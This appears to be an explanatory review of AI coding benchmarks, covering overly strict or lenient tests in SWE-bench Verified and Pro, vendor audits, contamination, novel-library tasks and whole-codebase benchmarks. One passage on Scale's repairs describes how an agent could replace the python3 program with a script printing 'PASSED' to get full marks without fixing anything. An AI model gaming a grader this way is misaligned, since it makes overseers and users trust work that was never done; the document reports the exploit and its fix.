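Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models to check all 500 tasks. Each model read the task description and the tests, and assessed whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both models predicted that some correct fix would fail. On 206 tasks where earlier evidence showed whether the tests were too strict, this method caught 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the others.

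They flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro's public set. In one Django task, a date widget crashes when someone enters an enormous year. According to the issue, the widget only needs to stop crashing, but to pass the test it must return the exact text `0-0-0`.

Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests in Verified and regraded 2,186 failed patches from the top 30 leaderboard entries, of which 61% passed. Loosening even a fair test lets more patches pass, so they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% passed. The difference suggests that the original tests had rejected many correct patches, but some of the 61% are probably wrong. Counting them all as correct would add 33 to 60 tasks to each entry's total, which Aggarwal and Hu treat as an upper bound.

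Tests can also be too lenient. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a project whose stronger tests for the same benchmark rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 entries. Wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted patches may partly cancel out in a total score, but these errors affect different tasks and can still put models in the wrong order.

### SWE-bench Pro and Scale's repairs

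When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro. Deng and colleagues had people check Pro's tests for relevance. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of Pro's 731 public tasks and withdrew the recommendation.

An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, using the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected each project, ran its tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five engineers formed their own view of each flagged task before consulting the automatic analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public set is broken.

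The defects were overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading instructions, and tests that checked too little. The engineers chose this last defect as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose it in 4.1%.

A model can still pass a broken task. The best model passed 80.3% of the public set, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these may have been easy to pass because their tests checked too little.

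OpenAI also had an interest in the result. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), a Chinese news post, reports that OpenAI rejected the benchmark just after xAI's Grok 4.5 had overtaken it, and relays accusations that OpenAI changed the test because it couldn't accept losing.

But Scale AI, which built the benchmark, found similar problems. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, which together make up 66% of the set. However, 228 of the repairs mainly concerned the grading software or environment. The categories closest to OpenAI's four kinds of defect contain 190 tasks: 141 with unstated requirements, 34 with insufficient tests and 15 with contradictions. That is 26% of the set, close to the 27.4% from OpenAI's agent review.

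Scale's engineers generally corrected the instructions and left the hidden tests alone. If the tests were at fault, they discarded the task. For each reworded task, a second engineer who had not seen the original or the gold patch had to write a solution that passed. In one repaired task, which involves finding the names of installed Mac applications, the original instructions led models to report `Sample.app`, while the test expected `Sample`. After the engineers added an instruction to remove the `.app` ending, all five systems solved the task, which no earlier configuration had done.

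Scale also moved grading out of the agent's environment. Previously, an agent could replace the `python3` program with a script that printed "PASSED" and receive full marks without fixing anything. The new grader applies the agent's patch to a clean copy of the project.

Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. Better instructions probably explain part of this score, but Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the models may also have memorized the fixes, which were public before the models came out.

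### Datacurve checks a competitor

Datacurve criticised SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI did, while promoting its rival benchmark, DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company picked 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on each task. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem.

| Benchmark | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected |
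|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 8.5% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% |

Datacurve gives slightly different figures for SWE-bench Pro on its own site, 8% and 25%. The 900 attempts per benchmark cover only 30 tasks, and if a test rejects one correct solution for using the wrong name, it will probably reject others for the same reason. If the sample is counted as 30 tasks rather than 900 attempts, the 24% has a margin of error of about 15 points.

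The audits by OpenAI and Scale support Datacurve's general criticism of SWE-bench Pro. Datacurve's favourable result for DeepSWE needs a separate check, which outsiders can make because the tasks are public. *Auditing DeepSWE* reports that four of the 113 reference solutions fail the tests for their tasks. The cause could be a broken task, an unreliable test or a change in other software.

*TestJack* (2026) finds underspecified instructions in 29 DeepSWE tasks, or 25.7%. Such instructions make grading unfair only if solutions must follow one particular reading to pass the official tests, so this figure is not the share of tasks whose tests wrongly reject solutions. In the two cases the paper examines in detail, every audited solution passed the official tests. One set of instructions leaves a program's starting state unclear, but the official tests check only a situation in which both readings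 give the same result.

### Passing a bad test from memory

Strict tests and contamination can reinforce each other. One task's tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the task never mentions. A model that has memorized Django's release notes can supply that name, while a capable programmer who has never seen the notes may build the same feature under another name and fail.

Suppose a share u of the tasks require an unstated detail, a model guesses such details with probability g, and it recalls those it cannot guess with probability r. If it can otherwise solve a share s of the tasks, and memory helps in no other way, recall adds

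s · u · (1 − g) · r

to its score. With s = 80%, u = 23%, g = 30% and r = 50%, that is 6.4 points. The model scores 73.6% on the contaminated test and 67.1% on an unseen test with the same flaws, although it can do 80% of the work in both. The unseen test removes the advantage of memory, but its score is further from the model's real ability. Correcting the tests would raise both scores to 80%.

Models do seem to pass many of these tests. OpenAI described the flawed Verified tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. Yet Claude Opus 5 later scored 97.0% on Vals AI's leaderboard, failing only 15 of 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. Recall is an obvious explanation, but stronger models may also be better at guessing what a maintainer would do, and the reviewers may have been too pessimistic.

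To separate these explanations, Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models for the unstated details with and without access to the repository, and comparing models released at different times. If a newer model can name `edit_only` from the issue alone but an older one cannot, memory becomes a more likely explanation, though the newer model may just be better at guessing.

Benchmark builders can reduce the problem by putting the required names in the instructions. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) describes several benchmarks that take names or requirements from the reference solution for this purpose. But too much detail gives away the solution, and Scale found 22 tasks where this had happened. The instructions for one specified the function and the block of error-handling code to change. The repaired version describes only the errors the program should produce.

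### Public tests leak, private tests require trust

Outsiders could examine SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE because their owners had published the tasks, but publishing them also created a risk that developers would train models on them. When tasks are private, readers have to trust the owner's account of the tests.

Dan and colleagues describe repairs to SWE-bench Pro's public set, but not to its 276 tasks built from startups' private code. If 26% of those private tasks had similar defects, about 72 would be affected, and outsiders could not identify them. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark of only ten tasks, so even one bad test could change a model's score by up to ten percentage points.

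Developers also publish results from internal benchmarks. Ganhotra cites OpenAI's Expert-SWE, on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement what the tasks were or how it had checked them. Ganhotra wants internal benchmarks to meet the same disclosure standards as public ones, including a list of any hidden requirements. Public audits can also be incomplete. OpenAI did not release its task-by-task judgements on either benchmark it audited, so readers cannot exclude the tasks it considers broken and recalculate the scores.

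An owner can disclose a sample and keep the rest private, as Pigott did by publishing 24 of ExpertCrowd-SWE's 100 tasks. A sample is most useful if an outsider chooses it at random. Even then, if ten of the 100 tasks were broken, a random sample of 24 would miss all ten about 5.5% of the time.

Delayed release allows a complete check. The owner keeps the tasks private while using them, then publishes them when it replaces them. It could also publish a cryptographic hash (a short code calculated from the files) at the start, so that readers can later confirm that the files have not changed. But buyers may already have relied on bad scores by the time the tasks are published. OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Verified 18 months after releasing the benchmark.

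A third option is to give the tasks to an independent organisation, which would run the models and let auditors inspect the tests under a confidentiality agreement. Readers would still have to trust the organisation, but it would have less to gain from a particular result. It could use a method like Aggarwal and Hu's to estimate how many tests are too strict and publish only the total. Their judges are commercial models, though, so using them would send the hidden tests to AI companies. Running an open model on the organisation's own computers would avoid this, but someone would first have to measure how accurately that model judges tests.

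### Would a maintainer merge the change?

Even accurate tests cover only part of what makes a change acceptable. A maintainer may reject working code because it duplicates an existing function or ignores the project's conventions. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) therefore ask whether the maintainer would merge the change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer-written checklist that covers behaviour, style and project conventions.

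The current version, FrontierCode 2.0, came out in October 2026. It has 43% more blocking criteria, which a solution must meet to receive any points. Claude Opus 5.5 led Cognition's launch results with 45.5%.

Some of these criteria deliberately test requirements that the instructions do not state. For example, if the instructions describe a bug in one part of the code and a related part has the same bug, the model should fix both. Cognition argues that a careful programmer can infer this from the codebase. In the Pylint task, by contrast, a programmer could not have inferred from the codebase that the new function had to be called `get_annotation`.

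The SymPy task is a closer call, because all three issues involved the same function. Aggarwal and Hu found cases where a strict test was probably right. When they forced a model to loosen fair tests, most of the extra passes came from five unflagged tasks. In four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

Solutions can look quite different from the reference and still pass the maintainers' checklists, but the checklists depend on their writers' judgement. Cognition also has a commercial interest, since it used the previous version to promote its own model, SWE-2. As an independent check, other maintainers of the same projects could review a sample of solutions without seeing the scores, then report how often they would have merged those that passed and rejected those that failed.

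## Does unseen code mean unseen requirements?

A fair test on unseen code can show that a model solved a task without having memorized the answer, but the task may still be routine. A programmer may have written a login form in a private project yesterday, and the model may have trained on thousands of similar forms. Using recent or private code controls only whether the model could have trained on that particular code.

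### How new a task can be

Suppose a website needs a login form that locks an account after five wrong passwords in a row. The table shows six ways to make this task new.

| Kind of novelty | The login form | Held-out tests that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded known task | A published exercise describes this form, and the tester rewrites the description | Rephrased HumanEval problems |
| New instance of a common type | Another website needs a form that locks after three wrong passwords | LiveCodeBench; new bug fixes in well-known projects |
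| Common type in an unfamiliar project | A company needs the form in its own private codebase | SWE-rebench tasks from obscure projects; SWE-bench Pro's startup code |
| Private or newly changed library | The company checks passwords with its own library, or with a public one that has just changed | Tests built around such libraries; some private-code tasks |
| Requirement against common practice | The form must tell users whether the name or the password was wrong, which websites normally hide from attackers | TEA-Bench-BR; other tests with altered requirements |
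| Whole system from a specification | The model must build accounts, logins and password resets from an empty folder | *E2E-SWE* |

These kinds of novelty can occur separately. Rebuilding a famous open-source library is a large job, but nothing in it is unfamiliar to a model. Even a one-line change can contradict what a model has learned about login forms.

A post-cutoff fix to Django usually reaches only the second row, because the model has already been trained on the project. Private company code nearly always reaches the third row, and SchrodingerRepo imitates this by changing the names in a known project. Private code reaches the fourth and fifth rows only if the task depends on the company's own libraries or unusual rules, as some of Real-SWE's tax and billing tasks may. Testers who want those kinds of novelty in every task have to add them deliberately.

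### Libraries the model has never used

Companies often write libraries for internal use, so models have no public code to learn them from. In *When Language Model Meets Private Library*, Zan, Chen and colleagues (2022) imitated this by renaming pandas, a popular Python library for tables of data, to `monkey`. They also renamed its functions, so that `isin` became `iscontain`. Codex solved 18.88% of 101 problems with the original names and 1.47% with the new ones.

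The renaming left the problems unchanged, so the team also wrote 50 problems for TorchData, a then newly released library. Codex solved 7.16% of these unaided and 25.03% when the prompt described the functions it needed. The same help raised its score on the renamed pandas only to 3.58%, perhaps because the familiar names interfered. *Private-Library-Oriented Code Generation with Large Language Models* (2023), a follow-up, also reports that Codex could not use `iscontain` correctly when given its documentation.

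Open models released after Codex had similar trouble. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 356 problems for two libraries that first appeared in 2024 and changed a great deal during 2025. Giving four models exact descriptions of every function a problem required raised pass@1 by 5 to 21 points, but even the best model, Llama-3.1-70B, solved fewer than half of the problems for either library.

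In one failure, the model had to multiply every element of an array by a number. According to the description, the library's multiply function needs at least one input in the library's own array format. The model didn't convert either input, so the program crashed. An agent that could run its code would have seen the error message and had a chance to fix the mistake.

Tests in esoteric programming languages suggest how much that chance matters. These languages are deliberately strange. Brainfuck has eight commands, and Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) sets 80 short problems, such as adding two numbers or encoding a message, in five of them. The top models solved all 80 in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of the esoteric languages, even with the language's documentation and up to five rounds of feedback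 from running the code.

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) then gave the same problems, in four of the languages, to agents that could edit files and run programs without limit. Each agent could submit up to three solutions per problem.

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Esoteric languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (extra-high effort) | 78.2% | 99.7% |
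| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 11.3% |

The strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code instead of writing it by hand. GPT-5.4 solved 79 problems when this method was allowed and 29 when it was forbidden. Written advice to use the method did not help Claude Sonnet 4.6, which still solved 12 problems, but a set of ready-made Python helper functions raised its total to 64.

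Finding a bug in Django and working out how to program in Brainfuck are different skills, so these results do not show that Kimi K2.5 recalled its answers on SWE-bench Verified. But a company that uses its own configuration language would learn something from the right-hand column that it could not learn from the SWE-bench scores.

### Libraries that have changed

A model can also know a library well but not the version a task requires. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) contains 328 Python problems, each built around a change such as a new function or a different set of arguments. The problems took about 350 hours to create, partly because most updates to mature libraries don't change how programmers call those libraries. An earlier set of 116 such problems was hard for the models of its time. GPT-4o reached a pass@10 of 39.9%, according to *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026).

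*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) automatically generated about 125,000 questions on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. Some questions show real code with a function call missing. Others ask for a function's name from its description, or for its exact list of arguments in a given version. The paper compares stable functions, which are the same in every version covered, with functions that were added, removed or altered between versions.

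| Model | Stable functions | Changed functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2% | 68.9% |

The gap was widest for the newest releases. Naming the version in the prompt made no difference, but describing the missing function raised scores by 10 to 20 points. This gain is weak evidence that documentation corrects outdated knowledge, because the description mainly identifies which function the programmer wanted.

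The models were tested without tools or reasoning. When the team let three of them reason about PyTorch, scores rose, but the gap still widened at the same rate from one release to the next. An agent could look up the installed version, but Cipollone and colleagues argue that it will do so only if it detects that its knowledge may be out of date. Old calls often still run, so there may be no error to prompt a check.

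Recent code doesn't necessarily test a model's knowledge of recent libraries. In a study of about 70,000 public dependency lists, many projects used library versions well behind the latest. A project that began last week may therefore depend on functions that have been in training data for years.

One way to make sure that a task depends on the version is to run solutions under both the old and new versions. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) does this for the VersionExec benchmark and discards any task on which GPT-5.4's solution passes under both. This removes tasks where the version change doesn't matter, but also tasks that GPT-5.4 solved with code that works in either version. GPT-5.4's score on the remaining tasks will therefore understate its ability.

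### Requirements that go against habit

A model that has learned the usual answer may give it even when the task calls for something else. *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by using GPT-5 to change one element of the logic in each of 1,518 reference solutions. GPT-5 also rewrote the task descriptions to match, keeping the wording as close as possible to the original. A similar change to the login form might make it lock the account after five wrong passwords in one day instead of five in a row.

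They measured how much of its original pass rate a model lost:

relative drop = 1 − (pass rate on altered tasks / pass rate on original tasks)

The control was a set of the original tasks, reworded without changing what the code had to do. On MBPP+, a set of short exercises, the average drop was zero for reworded tasks and 11.8% for altered ones. On BigCodeBench, whose problems require many different library functions, the drops were 5.4% and 45.9%. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, solved 48.6% of the original BigCodeBench tasks but only about 29% of the altered ones.

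Four programmers checked the altered tasks and judged 79% of those from BigCodeBench about as hard as the originals, with the rest split almost evenly between harder and easier. A change in difficulty therefore probably doesn't explain the larger drop, but the grading could still explain part of it. The altered tasks needed new tests, and if some of these were stricter than the task descriptions, they would have rejected correct answers. The rewording control kept the old tests, so it can't rule this out.

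To test whether models were reusing the original solutions, the team multiplied the relative drop by the average similarity between the models' answers and those solutions. For Llama 4 Maverick on BigCodeBench, this gives 0.395 × 0.236 = 0.093. The result is hard to interpret because programs for closely related tasks will share code anyway. A more direct check would be to run each failed answer on the original task's tests, since a pass would show that the model had solved the original task instead of the new one.

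Training can strengthen this habit even when the model never sees the test tasks. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate reference solutions for some BigCodeBench tasks and tested it on others. Its pass rate rose from 25.9% to 27.6%, but its combined index rose from 0.072 to 0.182. When the team instead rewarded the model for code that worked, its pass rate reached 26.8% and its index only 0.080. An ordinary held-out test would have ranked the imitating model slightly higher without revealing its greater trouble with altered requirements.

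Companies also have rules about how programmers should write code. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026) gave models 12 programming tasks, each with six rules, including two that went against common habits. One such rule was to analyse Python code with text patterns alone, although Python has a module for this. Models followed the conventional rules more than 99% of the time and the unusual ones about nine percentage points less often. Some models stated a rule correctly in their plan and then broke it in the code, so misunderstanding cannot explain every failure.

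Tang decided in advance which rules were unusual. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) measures this instead, by removing all existing examples of a certain kind of file from a project, having each agent write a new one several times, and recording the choice it made in more than half of its attempts. All four models returned a task's ID as a number, for example, so a requirement to return it as text would go against their default. A tester could do the same with the login form by leaving the error message unspecified and seeing what models write.

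### Building a whole codebase

The 186 tasks in *E2E-SWE* come from public projects in 11 programming languages, with a median size of 7,360 lines of code. An agent starts with a specification and an empty folder, and has no internet access. It has four hours to build a program that installs and passes every hidden test. The 13 tested models passed between 11.7% and 67.7% of the tasks.

Such scores reflect the size of the task as well as its novelty. *PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing single functions, single files or whole projects, using 58 public projects. The best methods produced correct code for 71.7% of the functions and 76.7% of the files, but only 31.0% of the projects. The methods differed between levels, so the comparison is rough. Still, all the tasks came from the same pool of projects, so less familiar code does not explain the much lower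 score on whole projects.

Some models also seem to have memorized the originals in E2E-SWE, judging by the benchmark's 12-token overlap measure. The table gives the number of tasks with overlap above 50% and above 75%. The last column gives the difference in pass rate, in percentage points, between tasks above 50% and the rest.

| Model | Tasks passed | Overlap above 50% | Overlap above 75% | Difference in pass rate |
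|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 25 | 10 | +9.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 30 | 13 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 0 | 0 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 24 | 8 | +5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 4 | 2 | – |

Claude Sonnet 5 exceeded 50% on two tasks. None of the other eight models did so on any task, though GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to the two leaders.

For the three Claude models with the most overlap, copying had no clear relationship with passing. Each model had only 24 to 30 high-overlap tasks, so each difference has a margin of error of almost 20 points or more, and a substantial benefit could go undetected. Any benefit would still have a limited effect on the total score. If Opus 5's 9.6-point advantage came entirely from memory, it would apply to 25 of 186 tasks and add about 1.3 points to its overall score.

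That calculation assumes that the high-overlap tasks were otherwise as hard as the rest. It also leaves out anything the model memorized that doesn't appear as copied text, such as how the original developers divided a program into parts.

A model can reach an overlap of 98% without reproducing the whole project, because the measure divides by the length of the model's own code. A model that copied half of the original and wrote nothing else could score 100%. Models generally wrote much less code than the original developers, and one missing feature is enough to fail a task.

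### What a complete specification leaves out

E2E-SWE wrote its tests first and then a specification that covers everything they check, so models are not graded on unstated requirements. It also ran the same 13 models on NL2Repo-Bench, an older benchmark that grades new codebases with the original projects' own tests. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 7.7% of the tasks there, and the best model passed 22.1%. NL2Repo-Bench's projects are smaller than E2E-SWE's, so requirements missing from the specifications probably explain much of the low scores.

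After this matching, few failures on E2E-SWE seemed to be caused by faulty tests. Claude Opus 5 audited 744 attempts and attributed at least one failed test to a faulty task in 3.9% of them. Opus 5 was also one of the four models whose attempts it audited, so an independent judge would be preferable.

A complete specification removes part of the programmer's job, which is finding missing requirements. Someone who asks for a login form may not have thought about locked accounts, and a good programmer would ask about them. SWE-bench Pro's added requirements supply details that the model would otherwise have to find out or guess.

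Two other benchmarks, ProgramBench and MirrorCode, leave some of this work to the model. The model gets documentation and a finished program that it can run but whose code it can't read. It has to try different inputs, work out what the program does and build its own version. The E2E-SWE paper points out that finding the requirements can then be harder than implementing them, which makes a low score difficult to interpret. The method also works only for programs that a model can run and test with different inputs, which excludes many libraries.

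In ordinary use, the correctness of a model's code depends heavily on how people phrase their requests. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) had 72 people write and revise Python programs with a model. Giving the requests a simple structure reduced hidden-test failures by only 8.7%, while requiring people to spell out limits, unusual cases and what the program must not do reduced them by 47.2%. Without those details, participants overestimated how much of the code was correct by about 23 percentage points. A benchmark with thorough specifications is therefore likely to overstate how well the same model would do for someone who writes a two-sentence request and trusts the result.

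Requirements also change while the work is under way. A user might ask for a lockout after three wrong passwords, then correct the number to five several messages later. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) builds test conversations from such corrections, each of which changes one value and leaves the rest of the request the same. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a model may resolve an ambiguity early and keep building on its first interpretation after the user has corrected it. That evidence comes from simulated conversations in which models had no tools, so coding agents may do better.

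*SWE-Touch* (2026) tests agents more directly by having a user make conflicting edits to the code during a task. Without the edits, GPT-5.5 solved 160 of 200 tasks and Qwen3-Coder solved 120. With them, GPT-5.5 failed eight tasks it had solved before but solved seven it had failed, for a total of 159. Qwen3-Coder failed 47 it had solved before and gained only nine, so its total fell to 82. Most of this difference in how well the two models adapt would not show up in a test without such edits.

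### When familiarity is part of the skill

Most working code resembles earlier code, and employers pay experienced programmers partly for what they remember. Someone who asks for a login form expects the programmer to know that a website should never store passwords as plain text, even if the request doesn't mention it. A model that didn't already know this would be less useful if it had to work it out each time, and dangerous if it failed to. E2E-SWE also allows for such knowledge, since its tests may check behaviour that follows from a standard convention in the field.

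Similarity to existing code is a poor sign of cheating. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that larger Qwen models generally lost less of their pass rate on altered tasks than smaller ones, even though their answers were often at least as close to the original solutions. The larger models seem to have been better at keeping the parts that still applied and changing the part that didn't.

The same knowledge can do harm when a project has unusual rules. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a Java project that lists forbidden constructs because its agents keep using them. Many are common elsewhere, such as `Instant.now()`, a standard way to get the current time. The paper argues that the training behind these habits also makes the model competent in Java, so the project needs to write down only the rules that differ from common practice.

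Familiarity is a legitimate part of a score if it also helps with the work the score is meant to predict. Knowing how login forms usually work helps a model write a new one, but having memorized the patch for an old Django bug helps with a new bug only if the same mistake turns up again. Knowing Django's layout falls in between because it is useful mainly to companies that use Django.

The right mix of tasks therefore depends on who will use the model. Suppose 70% of a company's requests are common tasks in its own codebase, and 30% depend on its private libraries. If a model succeeds on 90% of the common tasks and 50% of the private-library tasks, it will handle 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78% of the requests. The model would score 90% on a private test made up only of common tasks, even if it had never seen any of the company's code.
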